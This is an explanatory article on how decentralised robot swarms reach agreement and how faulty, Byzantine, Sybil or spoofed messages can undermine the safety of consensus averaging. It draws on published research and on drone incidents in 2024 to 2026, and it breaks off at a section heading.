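# Verifying safe collective behavior in decentralized robot swarms under faulty or spoofed messages

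## Robot swarms and how they decide together

A robot swarm is a group of robots, usually many and simple, that work on a shared task without a central controller. Each robot acts on its own sensors and on messages from robots nearby, and the group's behavior results from these local interactions. Researchers mostly use a definition from a 2013 review by Brambilla and colleagues, restated in *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017), in which the robots are autonomous, sense and communicate only locally, and have neither centralized control nor access to global information. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lists agriculture, environmental monitoring, construction and disaster response as fields where swarms have shown potential.

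"Local" is the most important word in that definition. The experiments in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) used between four and eight robots on open water. The robots had to gather at a point, spread out, cluster or monitor an area. They could be more than 200 meters apart but could sense and communicate over at most 40 meters, so a robot at one edge of the group had no direct information about the other edge.

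The messages are small. Drones broadcast their positions so that others can keep clear, and their headings so that a flock can turn together. Robots that measure something, such as radiation over a contaminated site, share their current estimates. Robots that choose among a few options, such as which path to take, send votes. A robot relies on these messages for information its own sensors cannot supply, so it can rarely check what it receives.

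If one computer receives all the robots' data and gives the orders, it is a single point of failure, and the traffic to and from it takes time. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, give these reasons against central control for a job like surveying the site of a nuclear accident. In remote terrain, there may be no infrastructure to carry that traffic. Decentralized control also suits large swarms. Only so many robots fit within radio range of any one robot, so a rule that uses only neighbors can work much the same way in a swarm of 10,000 as in a swarm of 100. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) make this point about their own design in *Safety in Numbers*.

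The drawback of decentralized control is that no robot sees the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini note that swarm robots often cannot tell when they have finished a job. If robots keep running after they have pushed scattered pucks into a pile, they may take the pile apart and rebuild it somewhere else.

### Safety, liveness and emergent behavior

A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that no two drones in a swarm ever come closer than two meters. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Winfield, Sa and colleagues, describes a small wireless swarm in which each robot drives forward and periodically sends out an "are you there" message. If the number of replies falls below a threshold, the robot may be leaving the swarm, so it turns 180 degrees. Once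 enough neighbors answer again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself. One liveness property for this swarm is that, however long it has been running, there will be a later moment when every robot has at least one other robot in range.

A swarm needs both kinds of property, because drones can satisfy the two-meter rule by never taking off, and even if a swarm always regroups, its drones may collide while doing so.

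Staying together is also an example of emergent behavior, a pattern of the whole group that no single robot's program contains. The program above contains only rules about replies and turns. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a swarm that travels toward an infrared beacon even though each robot can sense only whether the beacon's light reaches it, not where the beacon is. Robots at the front, in the light, keep a slightly larger distance from their neighbors than robots in the shadow behind them, and this small difference moves the whole group toward the beacon. In the experiments, this took at least five robots.

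This makes swarms hard to reason about, since an engineer can inspect one robot's entire program and find no beacon-seeking in it. Properties of individual robots also do not simply add up to properties of the swarm. Winfield and colleagues point out that even if every robot always has at least *k* neighbors in range, the swarm may have split into separate groups of *k* + 1 robots, with the groups out of contact with one another.

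### Agreement by averaging

Many swarm tasks require consensus, which means that the honest robots come to hold the same value. An honest robot runs its intended program and reports what it senses, though its sensors may be wrong. A flock, for instance, needs consensus on a heading to stay together.

Researchers model the swarm as a communication graph. Each robot is a node, and an arrow from robot *j* to robot *i* means that *i* receives what *j* sends. The robots with arrows into *i* are its neighbors. An arrow may run in only one direction, because one robot can have a stronger transmitter than another. Arrows also appear and disappear as the robots move.

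Every robot starts with a number, such as a measurement or a preferred heading. In each round *t* it replaces its number with a weighted average of its own value and those it has just received:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the value of robot *i* in round *t*, and w_ij is the weight that robot *i* gives to the value from robot *j*. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, call this the Linear Consensus Protocol and list the usual conditions on the weights. Each robot gives zero weight to robots it does not hear and at least some fixed positive weight α to itself and each neighbor, and its weights sum to 1. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, mention networks in which the robots never agree if the weights have no such minimum.

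Under these conditions, a robot's new value always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it averaged. If every robot follows the rule, the range of values in the swarm therefore never widens. In a fixed network, the range shrinks toward zero if at least one robot's information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The rule uses few resources, needs no map of the network and works in swarms of any size, which explains why Strobel and colleagues call it the prevailing way for swarms to average their values.

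### Four drones and one constant value

For example, four drones must agree on an altitude, and only the band between 10 and 12 meters is free of other traffic. Every drone hears every other, and all the weights are 1/4. Three drones are honest and start at 10, 11 and 12 meters. The fourth reports 100 meters in every round, whatever it hears.

After one round each honest drone has computed

(10 + 11 + 12 + 100) / 4 = 33.25

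and all three climb to 33.25 meters. The next round gives (3 × 33.25 + 100) / 4, or about 49.9 meters, and the one after that about 62.5. The honest drones started 89 meters below the false value on average, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance, so after *t* rounds they are at

100 − 89 × (3/4)^t

meters. By round 16 they are within a meter of 100.

The honest drones reached consensus after one round and have kept it since, so a program that checked only whether its neighbors shared its value would find no problem. LeBlanc and colleagues treat agreement and safety as separate conditions, and this example shows why that is useful. Their safety condition requires the honest robots' values to stay within the range of their starting values, here 10 to 12 meters. The three drones violate it in the first round by more than 21 meters.

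The error keeps growing because the fourth drone never updates. If it had started at the same wrong value of 100 but followed the rule like the others, all four would have settled at 33.25 meters. That is still a bad altitude, but the error would have stopped growing. Because the fourth drone reports 100 every time, the honest drones keep moving toward 100 as they average the reports. The rule doesn't store their starting values, so nothing moves them back toward their original average of 11.

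Under the standard conditions for consensus, a robot that never updates its value behaves exactly like one that has no neighbors and gives itself a weight of 1, which the conditions on the weights allow. If its messages can reach every other robot, the network still meets the requirement for agreement, so all the robots are guaranteed to converge on the false value of 100. In a sparse network they still reach 100, but more slowly, because the value has to pass through intermediaries.

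Zhang and Sundaram trace this result to earlier work on flocking, where the constant robot was a leader. The effect is useful when the leader is legitimate, because an operator can steer the whole swarm by steering one robot. But the averaging rule treats a leader the same as a drone with a jammed altimeter or one under an attacker's control. The literature calls a robot that misbehaves in such ways Byzantine, whatever the cause. Something similar holds for swarms that decide by voting. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) shows that stubborn robots and corrupted communication are mathematically equivalent terms in the equations.

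Giving the fourth drone less weight or adding honest drones slows the drift toward 100 meters but doesn't limit how far it goes. If the honest drones cut the fourth drone's weight from 0.25 to 0.05, which assumes they know which drone to distrust, they come within a meter of 100 after 88 rounds instead of 16. With 99 honest drones averaging 11 meters, one constant report of 100 and equal weights, it takes 447 rounds, or about 45 seconds at ten rounds a second.

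Three programs ran exactly as their designers intended, yet together they flew three drones out of safe airspace. The averaging rule could have bounded the result by discarding the most extreme values before averaging, as could a check on who sent each value. The flight controller could also have enforced a ceiling regardless of what the neighbors reported. All of these safeguards rely on assumptions, such as how many drones can misbehave at once, and their guarantees hold only if those assumptions do.

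### Robustness through numbers

For years, swarm robotics researchers assumed that large numbers and decentralized organization were enough to cope with both malfunctioning and malicious robots. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo call this an "original and pivotal assumption" of the field. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini made the claim most confidently in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, where they wrote that fault tolerance in swarms "comes for free" and may extend even to robots that actively thwart the group.

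They had some grounds for this. They examined how six kinds of fault affected five group behaviors in a swarm designed to surround an object. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and only six had a serious one. The case for redundancy also looks compelling in theory. If each robot fails independently with probability *p*, and one working robot is enough for the task, then a swarm of *N* robots fails with probability p^N. For ten robots and *p* = 0.1, that is one in ten billion.

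But one working robot is often not enough. The beacon swarm, for example, needs at least five. The calculation also assumes that a failed robot simply drops out. Demonstrations of robustness have often tested this kind of failure. In the trials on open water, the experimenters removed robots in the middle of the monitoring task, so those robots sent no further messages.

All six serious combinations anchored the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini explain that a robot whose motors fail while its radio keeps working remains part of the network and holds its neighbors back. A robot that has failed completely is nearly harmless, because the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it.

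Bjerknes and Winfield later measured the difference with ten e-pucks, small wheeled research robots, moving toward the beacon. When one robot had failed completely, the swarm took an average of 387 seconds to leave it behind, compared with 328 seconds if the failure had caused no delay. When only the robot's motors had failed, the swarm took 879 seconds. With two such robots, it reached the beacon in only six of ten runs. In a sense this is already a problem of misleading messages, because the stranded robot's infrared signal correctly marks its position, but its neighbors respond as if it were still traveling with them.

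Adding robots made the problem worse because a larger swarm has more members that can fail, moves more slowly, and must travel further to get clear of a failed one. In Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability model, a swarm of 40 robots has only a 0.5 probability of working. The model uses a failure rate taken from other robots and extrapolates from trials with ten robots, so the decline in reliability with swarm size is more credible than the specific figure of 40.

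Even fewer senders can do damage with outright false values. In 2020 simulations by Strobel and colleagues, 20 robots moved across a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones, which was 75 percent. Each robot averaged its estimate with those of robots within 50 centimeters, of which there were 2.4 on average. A single robot that always reported zero raised the honest robots' error by a median of more than 10 percentage points. The four-drone arithmetic implies that the estimates would fall all the way to zero. The honest robots probably avoided this because each mixed a fresh sensor reading into every update, and because the runs stopped after 1,000 seconds.

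*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) calls this pattern "robust-yet-fragile". The best networked systems withstand random failures of their parts but remain very sensitive to targeted attacks their designers did not plan for. The links that let robots help each other also let one robot's failure spread.

Redundancy still has some value. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) credits swarms with a degree of innate robustness to faults in individual robots. Protection against deliberate interference is much less developed. In November 2026, Zakir and colleagues wrote that the field has largely treated security as an afterthought, and that most studies still assume either that the list of members is fixed or that no robot is malicious.

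## Kinds of faulty and false messages

In the four-drone example, three honest drones receive the number 100 in every round. That number could come from a jammed altimeter, a radio that keeps repeating an old message, interference that turned a 10 into a 100, or an attacker who has taken over the fourth drone or is transmitting under its name from the ground. These causes call for different defenses, and cryptographic signatures, the most familiar defense, stop only some of them.

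### What a signature establishes

Each robot holds a secret key, and the other robots hold the matching public key. To sign a message, the robot uses its secret key to compute a short string from the text and sends the two together. A neighbor then checks the string against the text and the public key. The check fails if the text has changed on the way, for example from 10 to 100, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a string that passes.

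A valid signature shows who sent a message and that it arrived unaltered, but the message may still be wrong. A drone with a broken altimeter can sign an incorrect altitude, and so can a hijacked drone, because the hijacker can use its key. The signature also doesn't show when the drone signed the message, unless the message includes a time or a counter.

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for blockchains, the shared records that many computers keep and check together. A blockchain can securely accept only information that every participating computer can verify by calculation. Computers can't determine by calculation alone whether a forest has burned, so a person or machine has to observe it.

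Faults differ in who or what causes them, in what the neighbors see and in how far a signature helps:

| Kind | Who or what is at fault | What neighbors see | Does a signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: the robot stops completely | Its hardware or software | Silence | No, there is no message to check |
| Partial failure: the robot loses one function and keeps the others | Its hardware or software | Normal messages from a robot that moves or acts oddly | No |
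| Noisy sensor: readings scatter around the true value or sit to one side of it | The sensor | Plausible values that are somewhat off | No |
| Stale or replayed message: a genuine message arrives late, or a second time | A slow network, or someone who recorded the message | A value that used to be true | Only if the signed text includes a time or counter |
| Message altered in transit | Interference, or an attacker between sender and receiver | A value the sender never sent | Yes |
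| Malicious robot: it sends any value, but the same one to all neighbors | A fault in the robot, or whoever controls it | One value, the same for everyone | No, the robot signs with its own key |
| Byzantine robot: it may also send different values to different neighbors | A fault in the robot, or whoever controls it | Conflicting values, if the neighbors compare | Partly, because two conflicting signed messages expose it |
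| Sybil attack: one attacker poses as many robots | The attacker | Several robots that seem independent | Only if someone controls who gets a key |
| Spoofed outside signal, such as satellite navigation | A transmitter outside the swarm | Honest reports that are wrong, possibly all of them | Not on the robots' own messages |

A robot's neighbors see only its symptoms, and different causes can produce the same symptom. A silent robot may have crashed or moved out of range, or someone may be jamming the channel. *Anticipating Degradation* calls the root cause a fault and the resulting loss of function a failure. If debris on a motor stops a robot from driving, the debris is the fault and the inability to drive is the failure.

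LeBlanc and colleagues let both malicious and Byzantine robots update their values however they like and collude with one another. The difference between the two comes from the communication hardware. If robots broadcast by radio or observe each other, it is natural to assume that everyone in range receives the same information, so a misbehaving robot is at worst malicious. Separate links to each neighbor make Byzantine behavior possible, because a robot can then send different messages to different neighbors. Under these definitions, every malicious robot is also Byzantine, but not every Byzantine robot is malicious.

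A drone that sends different values to different neighbors can prevent agreement even when no single value looks wrong. Suppose the fourth drone sends 10 meters to one honest drone and 12 to another in every round. Both values are within the safe band, but the two honest drones average lists that are otherwise identical, so their results differ by (12 − 10)/4, or half a meter, after every round. They stay in safe airspace but never agree. They can catch the fourth drone by forwarding its signed messages to each other. Without signatures, neither could show the other that it had not made up the message.

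### How many robots may misbehave

No rule can help a swarm in which every robot sends false values, so any guarantee must assume a limit on how many do. LeBlanc and colleagues define three such limits. Let S be the set of misbehaving robots and V_i(t) the set of neighbors of an honest robot *i* in round *t*. Vertical bars denote the number of robots in a set, and ∩ denotes the robots that two sets share.

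- F-total: |S| ≤ F
- F-local: |V_i(t) ∩ S| ≤ F, for every honest robot *i* and every round *t*
- f-fraction local: |V_i(t) ∩ S| ≤ f × |V_i(t)|, for every honest robot *i* and every round *t*

An F-total bound therefore covers the whole swarm, while the other two cover only the neighbors of each honest robot. Any swarm that satisfies the F-total bound also satisfies the F-local one with the same F, but a swarm can satisfy the F-local bound with many more than F misbehaving robots. For example, 100 robots might form a ring in which each hears the five nearest robots on either side. If every fifth robot misbehaves, each honest robot has exactly two misbehaving neighbors out of ten. The swarm then meets the F-local bound with F = 2, although 20 of its robots misbehave.

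Whether the swarm can tolerate 20 faulty robots depends on where they are, because the local bounds must hold at every moment and the robots move. If three of the 20 drift into range of the same honest robot, the bound no longer holds, even though no other robot has failed.

The fractional bound allows more misbehaving neighbors when a robot has more neighbors overall. With *f* = 0.2, it allows two out of ten but none out of four. This is a problem at the sparse edge of a swarm, where a robot may have so few neighbors that a single misbehaving one violates the bound.

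Robots cannot check any of these bounds themselves. The designer chooses F, and the guarantee holds if that choice is right. A Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses several identities, makes the choice much harder because receivers count identities rather than machines. A single attacker with three identities already exceeds F = 2. Sybil attacks have long been a concern in computer networks, and researchers now study them for particular robot tasks, as in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026). A swarm that relies on F needs some way to detect false identities or to control who joins.

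### Should a design separate accident from attack?

A robot can respond only to the messages it receives. If a jammed altimeter and a hijacked drone both produce 100 in every round, any rule based on the messages must treat them identically, so a rule that withstands the hijacked drone also withstands the jammed altimeter. A designer who plans for the worst case also doesn't need to estimate how likely each fault is or what form it will take. Pacheco and colleagues follow this reasoning, using "Byzantine" for both faults and attacks, and their system does not distinguish between them.

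Faults and attacks can closely resemble each other. In one set of experiments, twelve small robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the color of the one "valuable" landmark among three. In some trials, up to four robots attacked by endorsing the wrong landmarks, refusing to vote, or blocking other robots' view and shining blue lights. But robots that nobody had tampered with also submitted wrong colors when something obstructed the camera or the lighting was unusual. Others got stuck because of poor obstacle sensors or wheels, and they contributed no more votes than a deliberately abstaining robot.

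An objection to protecting against the worst case is that it takes a lot of resources, while most faults are mild. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini examined 30 combinations of fault and group behavior, and half had no effect on the swarm.

Tolerating adversarial robots requires a better-connected communication network than tolerating crashed ones. A network's connectivity is roughly the smallest number of robots whose removal would split the rest into separate groups. If up to F robots crash, a connectivity of F + 1 keeps the others in contact. LeBlanc and colleagues report that consensus against F worst-case adversaries needs a connectivity of at least 2F + 1, because at 2F or less the adversaries can disrupt it. For F = 3, the required connectivity is seven rather than four. The classical algorithms that work at 2F + 1 also tend to need heavy computation, and they require robots either to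 know about parts of the network beyond their own neighbors or to hear every other robot directly.

Small swarms often lack the connectivity needed for worst-case protection. In the tile-floor simulations by Strobel and colleagues, a robot had 2.4 others in range on average, so at least one robot had no more than two neighbors. A network's connectivity cannot exceed the number of neighbors of its least connected robot, and tolerating even one adversary takes a connectivity of three. The robots also moved around and met others over time, so this comparison somewhat understates how connected they were. A designer who insists on worst-case protection may have to pack the robots closer together or buy stronger radios, but packing them closer isn't always possible when the swarm has to cover a large area.

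Accidents and attacks also call for different follow-up. Pacheco and colleagues expect most faults to be temporary, so their robots can regain influence afterwards. When a motor broke or a cable came loose during a trial, the team stopped and repaired the robot. Waiting for recovery would not be a reasonable response to a hijacked robot. *Anticipating Degradation* tries to predict failures, which makes sense for gradual problems such as debris building up on a motor but is of little use against an attacker who chooses when to act.

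So there is a strong case for treating breakdowns and attacks alike in the rule that handles incoming messages, but a weak case for doing so almost anywhere else, including when choosing F. The number of past breakdowns is decent evidence of how many robots will break down next month, but poor evidence of how many an attacker can take over, especially when all the robots run the same software.

### The robot with dead wheels and a working radio

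The stranded robot in Bjerknes and Winfield's beacon experiments does not fit well in any list of false messages, because nothing it sends is false. The robots in these experiments flash infrared light 80 times a second. To keep the group together, a robot that has gone 2.5 seconds without having to dodge a neighbor turns toward its estimate of the swarm's center, based on the flashes. A robot whose motors have died keeps flashing, so its neighbors keep turning back toward it. Signing the flashes would not reveal the failure, because every signature would be valid.

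The swarm always eventually escaped from a single such robot, though sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the broken one. Two such robots delayed the swarm for an average of 1,279 seconds, compared with 879 seconds for one and 453 seconds for two robots that had failed completely. Even in runs where the swarm got past both, it left up to three healthy robots behind.

In everyday terms this is a partial failure. But if the value a robot updates is its position, the robot also meets LeBlanc and colleagues' definition of malicious, because it shows every neighbor the same position but stays where it is instead of following the intended update rule. It affects the swarm's location much as the constant report of 100 meters affected the drones' altitude. Unlike the averaging drones, however, the healthy robots are also drawn forward by the beacon, and this attraction usually outweighs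 the stationary robot's effect.

Neighbors would have to compare what the robot sends with how it moves, since a signature can't reveal the problem. Shefi and colleagues explain that this is hard because a robot has to know its own heading and speed to work out a neighbor's speed, and robots' estimates of their own motion are very prone to error. Bjerknes and Winfield mention a method, inspired by the synchronized flashing of fireflies, by which working robots detect failed ones and drag them away. A robot with dead wheels and a working emitter would presumably keep flashing and go undetected. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, and that partial failures will be the difficult ones to detect.

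### An honest robot with a spoofed receiver

An attacker can also mislead a robot without tampering with it or its messages. Suppose one of the four drones takes its altitude from satellite navigation, and a counterfeit signal makes it compute 100 meters when it is at 11. The drone is still honest by the usual definition, and its signatures are valid, but its report is off by 89 meters.

LeBlanc and colleagues' safety condition requires the honest robots to stay within the range of their own starting values, so its effect depends heavily on whether this drone counts toward F. If the designer counts the spoofed drone as honest, that range is 10 to 100 meters. The four drones can then average their values, settle at 33.25 meters and satisfy the condition, even though they are flying more than 20 meters above the free airspace. If the designer counts the spoofed drone as misbehaving, the range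 is 10 to 12 meters, and a rule that meets the condition has to keep the other three drones inside it.

It is therefore sensible to count the spoofed drone toward F, even though it is not at fault. The guarantee then covers only the other three drones and does not limit where the spoofed drone flies. The same reasoning applies to noisy sensors, but there the size of the error matters. An altimeter that is ten centimeters off widens the range by at most ten centimeters, which most designers can accept. Beyond some threshold, the robot has to count as misbehaving, and the designer needs to choose that threshold before relying on any value of F.

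### One false signal for the whole swarm

All the drones in an outdoor swarm may well navigate by the same satellites. A counterfeit signal strong enough to reach one of them can then reach them all. The set of misleading robots is suddenly the whole swarm, and no F smaller than the number of robots holds, whether in total or among neighbors. Comparing notes may not help either. If the false signal shifts every computed position by the same amount *d*, a drone at position p_i reports p_i + d, and the difference between two drones' reports is

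(p_i + d) − (p_j + d) = p_i − p_j

If a spoofed satellite signal shifts every drone's position by the same amount, the drones still calculate their true separation. They keep their distance from each other while the formation flies somewhere it shouldn't. A signal that gave every drone identical coordinates would be easier to notice, because a simple camera or range sensor would show that the drones are not all in one spot. In either case, the correction has to come from a source that does not depend on the satellites.

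Livingstone (2026) explains in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that jamming overwhelms a receiver with noise until it can no longer determine its position, whereas spoofing supplies a stronger, counterfeit signal that the receiver treats as genuine. A jammed drone can usually detect that it has lost its position and land, but a spoofed drone gets no such warning.

According to Livingstone, Lithuania said in May 2026 that Russia was using counterfeit satellite signals to steer Ukrainian strike drones off course and into NATO airspace. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometers. One stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia on May 7, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on May 19. This is a government's account of an adversary in wartime, and it does not establish the cause of each incursion.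 The drones were not a swarm in the sense used here, but the same counterfeit signals would reach all members of a swarm flying within range at once.

A country's own military can also cause the disruption. Federal investigators found that US military jamming throughout the area caused the GPS on a small medical plane to malfunction before the plane crashed into a mountainside in New Mexico in May 2026, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). Pilots had received a warning in advance.

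Drone shows come closer to swarms in size, but the drones fly a program prepared in advance rather than deciding together. About 1,000 drones took part in a display at Sydney Harbour on May 25, 2026. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2026) reported that 89 were lost in collisions with water and ground, and recorded no injuries. The operator, SkyMagic, said in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" had made the drones' positions less accurate, and that a number of them had begun fail-safe landings. Those that reached the edge of the permitted area shut down and fell into the water, as designed. The problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsals or the checks just before takeoff.

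This account comes from the operator, and the bureau did not expect to finish its investigation until the last quarter of 2026. If it is correct, the drones detected that their positions had become unreliable, which makes the event more like jamming than spoofing. The event also shows how quickly a shared cause can bring the number of faulty drones to the limit a design tolerates. A designer who assumed that drones fail one at a time would probably not have allowed for 89 failures in a single performance.

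A drone show accident in Orlando in December 2024 involved missing and misaligned data but no attacker. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, about five of the show's 500 drones at first failed to accept their launch data. DroneXL (2025), a trade publication, reported from the same investigation that the launch parameter file had not properly reached several drones, and that the show's position was misaligned by 7 degrees, which brought the drones dangerously close to the spectators. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The board later concluded that several preventable errors before and during the show had led to the crash, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

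The drones could not have detected the 7-degree rotation by comparing positions with their neighbors. Rotating a whole formation leaves every distance within it unchanged, even though a drone 100 meters from the pivot ends up about 12 meters from where it should be. The drones could have noticed only that some of them were using different parameters from the rest.

Some mass failures have causes other than bad data. In July 2023, wind caused a show in Melbourne to lose 427 of its 500 drones, according to Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*. The pilot did not know that the control software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. The wind blew them out of position, and they began to collide.

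## What a safety guarantee for a group has to say

Engineers can inspect and test robots one at a time, and it is tempting to extend the result to the whole swarm with a short argument:

1. Every robot follows its rule.
2. The rule is safe when the messages are true.
3. Therefore the swarm is safe.

The drone with the spoofed satellite receiver shows why this doesn't work. All four drones follow the averaging rule, which is safe when the messages are true, because an average of altitudes between 10 and 12 meters also lies between 10 and 12 meters. But one drone reports the 100 meters its receiver gives it, and the group settles at 33.25. The safety argument also requires the messages to be true, and checking the robots' programs cannot establish that.

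Control engineers make this dependence explicit with assume-guarantee contracts. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) explains that a contract, much like a datasheet, lists what a component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers if those needs are met. The component satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption holds. For an averaging drone, the assumption is that every altitude it receives lies between 10 and 12 meters, and the guarantee is that its own altitude stays in that range.

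If all four drones satisfy this contract and start inside the band, they never leave it. The first reports all lie in the band, so the next altitudes do too, and these become the next reports. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) uses such contracts for groups, in which an agent's guarantee holds up to time *t* if its neighbors have met the assumption up to time *t*.

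A report of 100 meters breaks the chain in the first round. The other three drones still satisfy their contracts, but only because each contract is an implication, which is true whenever its assumption is false. An inspector could check each drone against its datasheet at 33.25 meters and find nothing wrong. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, on the general point: "Safety is a system property, not a component property."

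### The repaired guarantee

The repair is to stop assuming that messages are true and to specify which false ones the swarm must withstand:

for every x(0) in X₀, every *a* in A and every t ≥ 0: x(t) is in S

Here x(t) is the state of all the honest robots at time *t*, X₀ is the set of permitted starting states, and S is the set of safe states. A is a class of corruption patterns. Each pattern *a* specifies which robots misbehave and what they send, to whom and when. For the four drones, X₀ and S could both require every honest drone to be between 10 and 12 meters, and A could contain every pattern in which at most one drone misbehaves.

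One pattern is enough to refute such a guarantee, as the constant report of 100 meters does for plain averaging. A proof has to cover every pattern, including the one a well-informed attacker would pick. LeBlanc and colleagues assume the compromised robots know the whole network and what the honest robots intend to do.

A designer can always make the guarantee easier to prove by shrinking A. For example, if A contains only patterns in which every message is true, the guarantee holds for plain averaging, but it only repeats the original argument with its missing premise stated.

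### Four kinds of bound

Researchers bound the effect of false messages in four main ways, and a swarm can satisfy one bound while badly violating another.

Some guarantees keep the honest robots inside an interval they never leave:

m(0) ≤ x_i(t) ≤ M(0), for every honest robot *i* and every t ≥ 0

where m(0) and M(0) are the smallest and largest of the honest robots' starting values. W-MSR, an update rule that discards extreme values before averaging, gives this bound if the network is well enough connected. The interval comes from the robots' own starting values, not from a map of the airspace, so if one honest drone starts at 14 meters, the bound allows all of them to fly at 14. LeBlanc and colleagues recommend the condition for cases where the starting interval is known to be safe, so someone has to establish that separately.

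A deviation bound compares the outcome with what would have happened without the attack:

|x_i(t) − x*| ≤ Δ

where x* is the attack-free result. The three honest drones would have averaged 11 meters, so Δ = 0.5 keeps them between 10.5 and 11.5, which is stricter than the interval. With Δ = 5 they could go down to 6 meters or up to 16. This kind of bound suits measurement tasks, where a modest error in the swarm's estimate is tolerable but a large one is not.

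Other guarantees allow violations but limit their probability:

P(x(t) leaves S at some time) ≤ δ

In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the honest robots end up within a deviation bound Δ of the result they would have reached without an attack. Each robot first watches its neighbors for T₀ rounds without changing its own value. It gives every transmission a trust score between 0 and 1, based for example on the directions from which the radio signal arrives, and then averages only with neighbors whose mean score so far is above 1/2.

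The part of Δ that comes from trusting misbehaving robots shrinks in proportion to e^(−2T₀c²), where *c* is the distance between 1/2 and a misbehaving robot's average score. If *c* is 0.25, each additional 18 rounds of watching cuts this part by a factor of ten. The part that comes from wrongly rejecting honest robots shrinks in the same way, at a rate that depends on the honest robots' scores.

This theorem sets no limit on the number of misbehaving robots, as long as the honest ones form a connected network among themselves. Instead of an assumption about F, it assumes that the scores are informative and independent from round to round. A reflecting wall that makes the same attacker look trustworthy in every round would probably break that assumption. The theorem bounds only where the values end up, so it does not by itself rule out dangerous values along the way.

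A recovery bound accepts that the swarm will sometimes leave the safe set and limits how long it stays out. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

¬φ U_[0,α] G_[0,β) φ

where φ is the desired condition. The formula means that φ may be false (¬φ) until (U) some moment within α seconds, after which it stays true (G) for at least β seconds. An ordinary safety property would forbid even a brief violation, while "φ eventually holds" would be satisfied if φ held for an instant and then failed again.

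Chen and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated flock of 30 agents over 500 seconds. During three 50-second periods, random displacements moved 20 of the agents by up to 20 meters. The flock was supposed to reunite within 30 seconds and stay together for 30. In one of the worst episodes, it was still split 130.2 seconds into the run and reunited 72.7 seconds later, 42.7 seconds past the limit. It then stayed together for 47.2 seconds, until about when the next disturbance began. Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the flocking rule is resilient, which fairly describes the flock's behavior but not its performance against the 30-second limit.

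The averaging drones never recover. Even if the fourth drone falls silent after round 16, the other three stay above 99 meters.

### Agreement, validity and truth

Validity means that the value the honest robots agree on lies in a permitted set, usually the range of their starting values. Neither agreement nor validity requires that value to be close to the true value of what the robots are measuring. If the true pollutant level is 20 but dirt on their sensors makes three honest robots read 10, 11 and 12, they can agree on 11 and satisfy both conditions.

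Validity limits the error if the honest sensors are reasonably accurate. Suppose each honest reading is within ε of the true value θ. The smallest is then at least θ − ε and the largest at most θ + ε, so any value between them is also within ε of θ. LeBlanc and colleagues make essentially this argument for sensor networks whose honest readings fall in a narrow range. But ε has to cover the least accurate honest sensor. Without an attack, averaging lets many of the errors cancel. An attacker who can push the result to the edge of the honest range can make the whole swarm as inaccurate as that sensor.

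*SENATE* (2018), a design for agreement in wireless networks, uses a stricter condition called median validity. When the honest values are sorted, the agreed value must lie within *t* places of their median, where *t* is the number of faulty members the design tolerates. With nine honest robots and *t* = 1, the agreed value must fall between the fourth and sixth honest values. With seven honest robots and *t* = 3, all seven values are within three places of the median, so the condition is no stricter than requiring the agreed value to fall within the range of honest values.

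Validity is harder to define for positions because they have several coordinates. The natural extension of a range is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the honest points. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026), a study of machine learning with some dishonest participants, cites a proof that keeping the agreed point inside this hull requires *t* < *n*/(*d* + 1), where *t* is the number of misbehaving participants tolerated, *n* is the total number of participants and *d* is the number of dimensions. Ten robots that must agree on a point in three-dimensional space can tolerate at most two misbehaving members. Box validity is a weaker condition that only requires each coordinate to stay within the range of its honest values. If two honest drones propose the points (0, 0) and (10, 10), the box also contains (10,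 0), which may be inside a building.

A result inside the convex hull of the honest proposals can still be unsafe. Suppose one honest drone proposes to pass a tower five meters to the left and another proposes five meters to the right. Both proposals are safe, but their average is a course straight into the tower, and it still satisfies agreement and validity. For choices like this, the designer should require the result to be one of the honest proposals, a condition that the literature also uses.

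### When stopping is safe

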